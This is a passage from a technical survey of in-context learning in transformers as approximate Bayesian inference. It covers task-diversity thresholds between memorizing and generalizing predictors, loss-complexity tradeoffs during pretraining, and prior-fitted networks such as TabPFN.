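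Another test used the source with two independent coordinates. After 256 symbols, the researchers replaced the transition table of one coordinate or of both. The Bayesian predictor's prior gives such a change zero probability, so the predictor keeps averaging old evidence with new. Its forecast is the product of a separate forecast for each coordinate, and the divergence between products is the sum of the coordinates' divergences, so replacing both tables should add exactly twice as much loss as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's added loss was 0.350 bits with both tables replaced, close to twice its added loss with one replaced (0.345 bits). This doubling is only modest evidence for the Bayesian account, since any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and in the same way would show it. The stronger evidence is that the transformer's loss with both tables replaced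 was 0.416 bits, compared with 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

Two further tests used the training families but measured predictions at particular points in a sequence. When a symbol appears for the first time, the prompt contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the Bayesian predictor can still use the base frequencies inferred from other symbols. In one setting, after 64 symbols, this lowered its loss by 0.799 bits compared with guessing uniformly, and the eight-layer transformer's loss was 0.793 bits lower than that of a uniform guess. In the uniform-base source, guessing uniformly is optimal, and the transformer's loss was within about 0.0005 bits of the loss from a uniform guess. In a comparable setting with that source, a predictor that relied on symbol counts did more than 0.3 bits worse than uniform guessing because it treated chance variation in the counts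 as a pattern.

When a symbol appears again, a predictor can also raise the probability of whatever followed it before. To measure how much this copying helps, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on the same sequences in shuffled order, which preserves the counts but destroys the transitions. They tested both networks on ordered sequences. In a setting with strong transitions, the first transformer's loss after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits per symbol lower than the second's, and the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.262 lower than that of a version that used only frequencies. When the next symbol did not depend on the current one, looking for transitions slightly increased the loss of both the transformer and the Bayesian predictor. The evidence for this agreement is weaker beyond 64 symbols, because the exact calculation becomes computationally demanding.

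The network and the Bayesian predictor disagreed in one of the simplest cases, where the network was trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. On a 40% coin, the Bayesian predictor's loss after 256 flips was 0.151 bits above the minimum for that coin, and the network's was 0.130 bits above it. When a 20% coin turned into an 80% coin after 128 flips, the network's loss was at one point 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's, though by flip 256 it was slightly higher. The network trained on coins of every bias stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart in the same tests.

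Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 20% coin by four, and each head divides them by four. After 128 flips with about 26 heads, the odds are around 10⁴⁶ to one, and the exact predictor needs roughly another 128 flips from the other coin to bring them back to even. But odds of a thousand to one already give almost the same prediction as odds of 10⁴⁶ to one. The two-coin case may be hard to imitate because sequences from a single coin almost never reverse this sharply, so training did little to teach the network to track the difference.

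## Which prior a transformer uses when it has seen finitely many tasks

When researchers draw a new task for every training sequence, the training data and the wider task distribution give the same prior. When they train on a finite list of tasks, the two priors differ, and only a network that behaves as if it had the wider prior can handle tasks it has never seen.

### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

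Suppose someone draws $M$ tasks $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ from a wide distribution $p(\tau)$ and generates each training sequence from one of them, all equally likely. The number $M$ is the task diversity. The memorizing predictor uses the list as its prior, and the generalizing predictor uses the wide distribution:

$$p_{\text{mem}}(x\mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(\tau_i\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,\tau_i),\qquad p_{\text{gen}}(x\mid c)=\int p(\tau\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,\tau)\,d\tau$$

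The memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor are both posterior predictive distributions. The memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training tasks, so a network that minimized its training loss would match it. The generalizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on new tasks from the wide distribution.

In linear regression with standard Gaussian weights and noise variance $\sigma^2$, each predictor estimates the weight vector and applies it to the new input. The memorizing predictor averages the training vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$, giving most weight to those that fit the examples:

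$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i w_i,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2}+\dots+e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that $w_i$ makes on the examples in the prompt.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, because each weight has a prior variance of 1.

Take a single weight, two training tasks with slopes +1 and −1, and a noise variance of 0.25. A prompt then comes from a new task with slope 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every input be 1 and every output fall exactly on the line. The table compares the estimated slopes with those for a prompt from the training task with slope +1:

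| Examples | Slope 0.3, memorizing | Slope 0.3, generalizing | Slope +1, memorizing | Slope +1, generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the new task, the memorizing predictor's posterior concentrates on the wrong slope, +1, because its prior contains only two slopes and +1 is closer to the true one. With real noise, a single example would favour −1 about 27% of the time, and ten examples would do so about 3% of the time. On the training task, the memorizing predictor is almost exactly right after one example, while the generalizing predictor still shrinks its estimate towards zero.

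As the list of training tasks grows, it covers more of the space of possible tasks, and the two predictors' predictions converge. Memorizing a long list therefore lowers the training loss only slightly.

### The task diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023) trained transformers on regression tasks with eight weights, a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 examples per prompt. They set the number of training tasks to different powers of two, up to about a million. Every sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so only the set of tasks was finite. They trained their main network, which had eight layers, on 128 million sequences.

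With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorizing predictor, which is optimal on training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, the network's predictions moved towards ridge regression, and its error on new tasks fell well below the memorizing predictor's. Its training loss was then higher than the memorizing predictor's, even though gradient descent was minimising only training loss.

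One possible reason is that the network had not trained long enough to learn a longer list. If so, more data should move it towards the memorizing predictor at every task diversity. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per task. More data did move the network towards the memorizing predictor up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks upwards it moved the network closer to ridge regression, on both training and new tasks. The task diversity threshold is the point where this effect reverses. Just above it, the network had seen each task about 3,900 times even in the shortest runs, so the training data contained ample evidence that the tasks repeat.

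The network might also have memorized the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smoothed prior, which replaces each training task with a small Gaussian centered on it. They chose the Gaussian width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still had a lower error on new tasks than this smoothed predictor. This result rules out uniform blurring of the training tasks, but not every form of imperfect memory.

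The result also does not depend on a built-in tendency towards ridge regression. When the tasks were drawn from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal, there was a threshold in the same range. Above it, the network's performance approached that of a network trained on an unlimited supply of such tasks, so it had evidently learned something about the shape of the wide distribution from a finite sample.

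The threshold depends on the problem and the network:

- **Dimension:** The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 weights, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is modest, since the number of tasks needed to cover the space rises exponentially with dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension rose.
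- **Weight decay:** This training penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, but the resulting networks matched ridge regression less closely.
- **Model size:** A four-layer network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the eight-layer network had no effect.

Two theoretical papers also connect task diversity with performance on new tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses tasks that lie in low-dimensional subspaces. It finds that a model trained on diverse data learns the tasks' common structure first and can then solve tasks that have zero probability density under the training distribution. Experiments with GPT-2-style transformers agreed with the theory. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) considers functions that depend only on a weighted sum of the input's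 coordinates. With the number of training prompts fixed, a larger pool of tasks narrowed the gap between errors on training tasks and on new ones. A learner with fixed features improved on new tasks but got worse on the training tasks. A learner that could adapt its features improved on new tasks mostly without getting worse on the training tasks, so the trade-off that Raventós and colleagues observed is avoidable in some settings.

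### Generalization that fades during training

Near the threshold, a network's behaviour also depends on how long it has trained. Panwar and colleagues noticed that with intermediate task diversity, the error on new tasks falls and then rises again as training continues. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, again using eight-dimensional regression and 16 examples.

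Carroll and colleagues' fully trained networks behaved like the memorizing predictor with up to 128 tasks and like ridge regression with 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorizing predictor. These task counts are far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, but the two studies used different networks, noise levels and training schedules. They also used different criteria, since Carroll and colleagues looked at where training ended and not at the effect of adding data.

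If memorizing has a lower loss, why does the generalizing solution appear at all, and if the generalizing solution is easier to learn, why does it go away? Carroll and colleagues answer both questions with a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference over the weights of models such as neural networks. After $n$ training samples, the posterior log odds of a memorizing solution against a generalizing one are approximately

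$$n\,(\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})-(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{gen}})\ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is a solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. The loss advantage of memorizing grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity penalty grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so a simpler solution with a higher loss can be more probable at first and less probable later. With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 50, the two solutions become equally probable after about 670,000 samples. A longer list of tasks might halve the loss gap and double the complexity gap, which would delay this point to about 3 million samples.

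Measurements on the trained networks partly support the explanation. As the number of tasks grew, the loss gap shrank and the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of the ridge networks near the point where transience began. But the estimate stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks. The researchers could not measure the complexity of memorizing long lists, because no network trained on a long list ended up memorizing it.

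The formula also implies that a network trained on any finite list of tasks will eventually memorize it, yet networks trained on more than 362 tasks never switched from ridge regression to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without reaching a conclusion. The network may be too small to memorize the list accurately, training may have been too short, the weights may lose the ability to change, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference on this point. Lack of storage seems an unlikely cause, because 362 tasks with eight weights each amount to under 3,000 numbers, but the network must also be able to compare all of them with a prompt.

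### Pretraining as a contest between two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar tradeoff into a formula for a network's actual predictions. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings:

| Setting | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Averages the training urns, weighted by fit to the balls drawn so far | Counts each type and adds one, as in Laplace's rule |
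| Linear regression | A weight vector | Averages the training vectors, weighted by fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels, shown with noise | Uses the labels of similar training items and ignores the prompt | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

They located each network between the two predictors with a relative distance, which is 0 when its outputs match the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match the memorizing one. Writing $d$ for the difference between two sets of predictions, the formula is

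$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(\text{network},\text{gen})-d(\text{network},\text{mem})}{d(\text{gen},\text{mem})}\right)$$

In all three settings, the distance was close to 1 for networks trained on few tasks and close to 0 for networks trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, it started low and rose during training.

Wurgaft and colleagues then treat pretraining as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. They model the network's output as an average of the two, weighted by their posterior probabilities after pretraining. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds of memorizing against generalizing equal the log likelihood ratio on the training data plus the log prior odds.

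With log loss, the log likelihood of the training data is minus the average loss times the number of samples, so for an ideal Bayesian the log likelihood ratio in favor of memorizing would grow in proportion to the training steps $N$. Neural networks learn more slowly than an ideal Bayesian, and their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of data. Summing these diminishing gains over $N$ steps gives an effective sample size of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

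The prior odds come from complexity. The researchers assume that a predictor's prior probability is $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements it. No algorithm can calculate that length in general, so they compressed each predictor's code and stored data with standard tools and used the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor's file has to include the list of tasks, so it grows with task diversity. The log odds are then

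$$\eta=\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}})}_{\text{loss}}-\underbrace{\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

and the weight on the memorizing predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the complexity term is 20, and $\gamma$ times the loss gap is 0.05. After 40,000 steps, the loss term is 0.05 × 200, or 10. This makes $\eta$ equal to −10, so the memorizing predictor has almost no weight. After 160,000 steps, the two terms are equal and each predictor has half the weight. After 250,000 steps, the memorizing predictor has 99% of the weight.

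For each configuration of network and data, the researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and held out the rest. Across 72 configurations, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' regression outputs and matched 92% of their classifications. In the urn setting, its rank correlation with the networks' predictions was 0.97. The weights on the memorizing predictor correlated at 0.98 or more with the relative distances, which the researchers had not used in the fit. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for instance, the formula predicted that the networks would memorize much earlier than they did.

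Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which generalization gives way to memorization:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks increase the complexity term and shrink the loss gap, so $N^*$ grows faster than the number of tasks. In the example above, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss gap multiplies $N^*$ by 16, from 160,000 steps to 2.56 million. Wurgaft and colleagues checked this in the urn setting with runs of up to 10 million steps. The predicted times matched well for smaller numbers of tasks, but with 256 and 512 tasks the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

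The formula also describes the effect of network size through $\beta$, but doesn't explain it. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted $\beta$ was lower, which means a smaller penalty for complexity. This agrees with the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which larger networks had higher thresholds.

The fit depends partly on choices the researchers made by hand. The formula does not apply to the earliest part of training, and they chose the cut-off by a rule of thumb. In three classification configurations, they multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five, because the compressed files did not reflect how much harder it was for the transformer to learn to copy labels. The formula also implies that the relative distance eventually reaches 1, but with a constant learning rate (the size of each weight update) it often levelled off before that. Gradually reducing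 the learning rate helped in some runs but not in others that differed only slightly.

### Whether generalization lasts at high task diversity

The two teams disagree about what would happen with much longer training. Raventós and colleagues expect the threshold to become a sharp transition as the data per task grow without limit, with networks above it staying at ridge regression. When they trained their small network four times as long, up to 2 million steps, the threshold did not move, and networks above it continued to approach ridge regression on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that any lasting loss advantage eventually outweighs any fixed complexity penalty. The threshold would then mark only the number of tasks at which networks take longer than the experiment to leave ridge regression.

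Wurgaft and colleagues say their regression experiments refute the claim that longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. With 256 and 512 tasks, their networks got closer to ridge regression over 100,000 steps, but they approached the memorizing predictor faster, so their distance from ridge regression rose relative to their distance from the memorizing predictor.

Both teams' measurements can be correct. For example, if the squared distance between the two predictors is 100, a network at squared distances of 30 from the generalizing predictor and 90 from the memorizing one has a relative distance of 0.20. If training reduces these distances to 8 and 58, the network is closer to both predictors, but its relative distance rises to 0.25. In this case, errors unrelated to either predictor are shrinking while the network drifts slowly towards memorizing.

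A rising relative distance shows which way the model is drifting, but not whether it will drift all the way. The experiments also differed in noise, network size and number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues used at most 4,096 tasks, while the eight-layer network's threshold was above 16,000 tasks.

Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a true critical diversity, above which a network trained on sequences from many random chains never switches to memorizing. The evidence is a power law, fitted to runs with fewer tasks, that diverges at about 7,000 tasks with an exponent of about 2. Under such a law, going from 3,500 to 5,250 tasks multiplies the fitted quantity by four. It is hard to tell true divergence from very fast growth with this kind of fit.

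*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for documents generated from a finite set of topics. The best in-context predictor there is a linear function of the word counts, so a network has to learn about $K^2$ numbers, where $K$ is the vocabulary size, however many topics there are. Memorizing $D$ topics means learning about $D\times K$ numbers. With 50 words and 1,000 topics, that is 50,000 numbers instead of 2,500, so the network learns the in-context solution first. It keeps this solution for longer when there are more topics, but eventually switches to memorizing. Trained transformers approached the memorizing solution at the predicted rate across a range of vocabularies, numbers of topics and corpus sizes. This supports a finite transition time in a setting simple enough to solve, though regression networks may still behave differently.

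### Simplicity from the training objective

Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues study the complexity of what a network learns over pretraining. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the complexity of the model that a network infers from a single prompt. It starts from data compression, where a predictor that gives the next item a probability $p$ can encode that item in $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total number of bits for a sequence is its summed next-token loss. Information theorists call this scheme prequential coding.

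A learner that fits simple patterns quickly has a lower total log loss. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule has a total loss of about 3.5 bits, while a predictor that always assumes a fair coin has a loss of 10. After five heads and five tails, Laplace's rule has a loss of about 11.4 bits and the fair-coin predictor again has 10. Laplace's rule loses the extra 1.4 bits because it has to learn the coin's bias from the data. A network that minimises this total over many tasks therefore learns to balance fit against complexity when it reads a prompt.

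To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a second set of transformers to predict items that had already appeared in the prompt, which rewards only fitting the prompt. Both sets did equally well with long prompts. With short prompts, the transformers trained to predict new items had lower errors, and on noisy curves they inferred simpler functions. But next-token training does not guarantee good compression on every task. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that only tracked how often each answer occurred, while small transformers trained on the game did much better.

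Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their framework is more general than the Bayesian one because it needs no prior over tasks. They cite the task diversity threshold as a case the Bayesian account gets wrong, and suggest that the network may lack the capacity to represent a complicated prior and so learns a simpler, broader one. This explanation is possible, but like the Bayesian explanations they criticise, it is made after the fact, and it does not predict where the threshold lies. The two frameworks are closely related, since a code length of $K$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-K}$. Wurgaft and colleagues use this correspondence for their prior.

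### "Non-Bayesian", or Bayesian with a simplicity bias?

Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network's predictions differ from those of the memorizing predictor, which is Bayes-optimal for the actual training distribution. This difference rules out the version of the Bayesian account in which the prior is the list of training tasks. In the argument from next-token training, the false premise is that the network reaches the lowest loss. The network stops at a solution with a higher loss, and more data do not correct this within the range tested.

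Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The generalizing predictor is exactly Bayesian under the wider prior, and a learner with a strong enough bias towards simple solutions could rationally settle on it despite its higher loss. The close fit with only three parameters is evidence for this view, since merely redescribing the behavior as Bayesian would not predict when a network starts to memorize. Carroll and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" to describe pretraining rather than in-context learning. If training followed the Bayesian posterior over weights, all their networks would eventually memorize, but some never did.

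The parameter $\alpha$ is a weak point in the reply. Exact Bayesian updating counts every training sequence in full, so the evidence for memorizing grows in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a hundred times as much data increases that evidence only tenfold. This discount realistically describes how networks learn, but it does not follow from Bayes' theorem, and the fit is worse without it. "Approximately Bayesian, with a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data" is therefore a fairer description than "Bayesian with a simplicity bias".

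The formula also departs from Bayesian inference within the prompt, because its weights on the two predictors depend on training time and task diversity but not on the prompt. In the example with slopes of +1 and −1, ten outputs of 0.3 are more than 5,000 times as probable under the generalizing predictor's prior as under the memorizing predictor's. A Bayesian who still considered both priors possible would shift heavily towards the generalizing predictor while reading such a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their formula only on sequences from training tasks, where such prompts are rare, and they name new tasks as an important next step.

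## Prior-fitted networks, trained to do Bayesian inference

When a network trains on a fixed list of tasks, researchers can only find out afterwards which prior its predictions imply. They can instead choose the prior first, write it as a program that generates tasks, and draw a new task for every training step. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea into a general method and called the result a prior-data fitted network, now often shortened to prior-fitted network.

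The method is a form of amortized inference. Conventional Bayesian software runs a new, often slow computation for each dataset. An amortized method does most of its computation once, when it trains a network on many simulated datasets, and then predicts from a new dataset in a single pass through the network. The new dataset serves as the prompt and the weights stay fixed, so a prior-fitted network learns in context as a language model does.

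### The training loop

1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a random function.
2. Draw a dataset from the task, consisting of inputs and their labels.
3. Hide one or more labels, and give the network the remaining examples along with the inputs whose labels are missing.
4. Score the network's predictions for the hidden labels by log loss, and adjust the weights by gradient descent.
5. Start again with a new task.

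The program draws a task and generates data from it, but the network receives only the data. With the bag of fair and 80%-heads coins, for example, all runs that begin with three heads give the network the same input, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest loss is the frequency of a fourth head among those runs, which is the posterior predictive probability of 0.74.

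Müller and colleagues prove the general case by the same reasoning as for next-token training. The posterior predictive distribution has the lowest expected log loss in every context. The proof covers only datasets that the prior can generate, because other datasets don't contribute to the average loss.

The training loop only requires sampling from the prior, whereas the main conventional methods require a formula for a probability density. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by a long random walk, needs the posterior density up to a constant. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, needs the joint density of tasks and data. For many priors, these formulas are hard to write down even though simulating data is easy. For example, Müller and colleagues wrote a prior for handwritten characters in 55 lines of code that draw random straight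 strokes.

Their network is a transformer without position information, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions. The queries attend to the examples but not to one another, so the network predicts each hidden label separately and leaves out the dependence between labels. For the two-coin bag, the probability of two heads in a row before any flips is 0.445, but multiplying the separate predictions gives 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. In *TabMosaic*, Kim, Hong and Park (2026) extend the method to any set of hidden cells in a table. They prove that the joint posterior predictive distribution minimises their training loss, provided that the choice of which cells to hide does not depend on the cells' values.

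### Continuous outputs

The regression experiments described earlier used squared loss, so their networks could output only the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Prior-fitted networks output a whole distribution by dividing the range of possible labels into bins and giving each bin a probability. Müller and colleagues place the boundaries so that each bin is equally probable under the prior, so bins are narrower where labels are common. The density inside a bin is its probability divided by its width, so a bin of width 0.05 with probability 0.1 has a density of 2. They replace the bin at each end with half of a Gaussian so that no label has zero density.

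With enough bins, such a distribution can approximate almost any density as closely as desired. Using bins also made training more effective. Even when the exact answer was a Gaussian, networks with bins did much better than networks that output a Gaussian.

### Exact answers and the cost of getting them

Gaussian processes are the standard test, because their posterior predictive distribution has an exact formula. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function sets how similar the values at nearby inputs are. In the main test by Müller and colleagues, function values had a correlation of 0.99 at inputs 0.1 apart and 0.61 at inputs 0.6 apart. The network's predicted means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss stayed close to the exact predictor's on datasets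 with up to 2,000 examples and five input variables, and came closer when the network trained on more simulated datasets.

As in Feder and Urbanke's tests, a transformer's agreement with the exact Bayesian predictor is stronger evidence of Bayesian inference when that predictor does badly. *Universal priors* (2026) reports such a case, in which the task is to estimate many unknown quantities from noisy observations when the distribution they come from is also unknown. The researchers used priors with only two, five or ten candidate distributions, chosen so that the exact Bayesian estimator has a fairly large excess error on them. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator was small compared with that error.

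In practice, users of Gaussian processes rarely know the right smoothness, scale and noise level, and there is no exact formula once these have priors of their own. The same is true of Bayesian neural networks, which put a prior on a network's weights. The table shows how much faster the prior-fitted network made its predictions than the usual approximations:

| Prior | Conventional method | Speed advantage |
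|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, unknown settings | Fit the single most probable settings | Over 200 times |
| Gaussian process, unknown settings | Monte Carlo sampling | 1,000 to 8,000 times |
| Bayesian neural network | Variational inference | 1,000 times |
| Bayesian neural network | Monte Carlo sampling | 10,000 times |

On the Gaussian-process prior, the network's predictions were also closer to the true distribution than those of either conventional method. The figures for Bayesian neural networks compare the time needed to reach the same loss, with the network running on a GPU and the sampler on a CPU, where the sampler ran faster than on a GPU. None of the figures include training, which took up to a few days on one GPU. The network therefore saves time for someone with many datasets and one prior. With a single dataset, or a prior that changes with every problem, a conventional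 sampler may well take less time overall.

### TabPFN and its successors

The most widely used prior-fitted networks predict one column of a table from the others. In a first trial, Müller and colleagues trained such a network on a prior that generated data from neural networks with random weights and architectures. They then compared it with seven other methods on 20 real tables, giving each method only 30 labelled rows. The network had the best average rank, 2.8, against 3.4 for the tree-learning program XGBoost. After a little over three hours of training, it took 13 seconds for all the tables. XGBoost took 21 hours, mostly because the researchers tuned its settings separately for each table. They had also used six other real datasets to set the ranges of the prior, so the prior did not come only from assumptions made in advance.

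TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues released next, drew its training tables from structural causal models as well as from neural networks. A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each depends on some of the others through a function with added noise. The program generates a random model, produces rows from it, and treats one variable as the label. Version 2, published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees (the family that includes XGBoost) on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company that develops the models, gives their growing limits:

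| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

A variant of version 3.5 (September 2026) that does extra computation for each prediction ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It beat the strongest method without pretraining on 96% of the data splits. Other users have applied the models well outside the usual benchmarks. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes predictions made without changing the weights, in a fraction of the time it takes to tune and fit XGBoost.

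These results show that the prior is useful, but they are weak evidence of how closely the networks approximate Bayesian inference. No one can compute the exact posterior for a prior over random causal models, so TabPFN's predictions cannot be checked against it. A network that departed from the exact posterior in a way that happened to suit real tables would score even higher. By default, version 3.5 averages eight predictions, each made on a different reordering of the same dataset. This is a small sign that its inference is inexact, because exact inference would give the same prediction for every ordering if the prior treated all orders alike.

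### Posteriors over latent variables

Scientists often want the posterior, such as the plausible range of a drug's effect, rather than a prediction of the next observation. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the training target. Its program draws latent variables from a prior, generates a dataset from them, and trains the network to recover the latent variables from the data.

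Many values of the latent variables can fit the same dataset, so the network has to produce samples from a distribution. Reuter and colleagues used flow matching, a technique from image generation. For each simulated dataset, the program draws a point of random noise and moves it part of the way along a straight line towards the true latent variables. The network receives this intermediate point and the dataset, and learns to predict the direction of travel. The same intermediate point can lie on the way to many values, so the network learns the average direction. Following these averages step by step turns fresh noise into approximate samples from the posterior.

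The researchers tested the method on 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets. They compared its samples with an exact solution where one existed, and otherwise with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampler. One measure trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means that it always succeeds:

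| Statistical model | Datasets | Network | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | Synthetic | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Generalised linear models | Real | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Factor analysis | Synthetic | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Factor analysis | Real | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian mixtures | Synthetic | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixtures | Real | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The network did best relative to the other methods when the posterior was far from Gaussian. In one mixture problem the posterior had two peaks, and the network reproduced both while the variational methods did not. But a score of 0.88 means that the classifier could usually tell the difference, so the network's inference was only approximate for the harder models. On real data, the network did much worse than the variational methods for factor analysis by another measure of distance, which Reuter and colleagues tentatively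 attribute to numerical problems. With 20 or 50 latent variables, the network was no better than its competitors. It was faster than the sampler on each new dataset, but training took far more computation than running the sampler, and each variant of each statistical model needed its own network.

### What a transformer needs in order to compute the distribution

The proof by Müller and colleagues identifies the best possible output, but doesn't show that a transformer can produce it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, do this for Gaussian-process regression by writing down suitable weights. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior predictive distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$:

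$$\mu=k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \tau=\kappa+\sigma^2-k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k$$

Here $y$ lists the labels, $k$ the covariances between the new input and each example, and $G$ the covariances among the examples, while $\kappa$ is the prior variance at the new input. Each formula requires solving a set of linear equations. In the construction, each attention layer performs one step of an iterative solver on both sets at once. Each step compares the current predictions with the targets and corrects a fixed fraction of the error, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new input.

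With one example whose label is 1.5, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.8 between the example and the new input, the exact mean is 0.8 × 1.5/1.25 = 0.96 and the exact variance is 0.74. With a step size of 0.5, the first four layers estimate the mean as 0.60, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.94, so each layer removes a little over 60% of the remaining error.

A small feed-forward network then converts the mean and variance into bins. The score of a bin with midpoint $m$ is $\mu m/\tau-m^2/2\tau$, the logarithm of the Gaussian density apart from a constant, and rescaling the scores into probabilities removes the constant. Kang and colleagues prove that the distance between this output and the exact distribution is at most of order

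$$e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\delta+\frac1C+\varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the number of attention layers, $C$ the number of bins, $\delta$ the error of the feed-forward network and $\varepsilon$ the probability outside the range of the bins. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the equations are harder to solve. In experiments with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, the error fell as either number increased.

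The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The networks trained in the experiments were less constrained than the hand-built one, but they kept its pattern of zero weights and its restricted queries and keys, so they are only modest evidence about what an ordinary transformer learns. Kang and colleagues list the conditions under which standard training finds such a solver as an open problem.

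### Datasets larger than in training

Bayes' theorem applies to a dataset of any size, but a network is trained only on datasets up to some size. TabPFN's second version was trained on tables of up to 2,048 rows and still did well on tables with 10,000 rows. Kang and colleagues use their construction to explain how this can happen.

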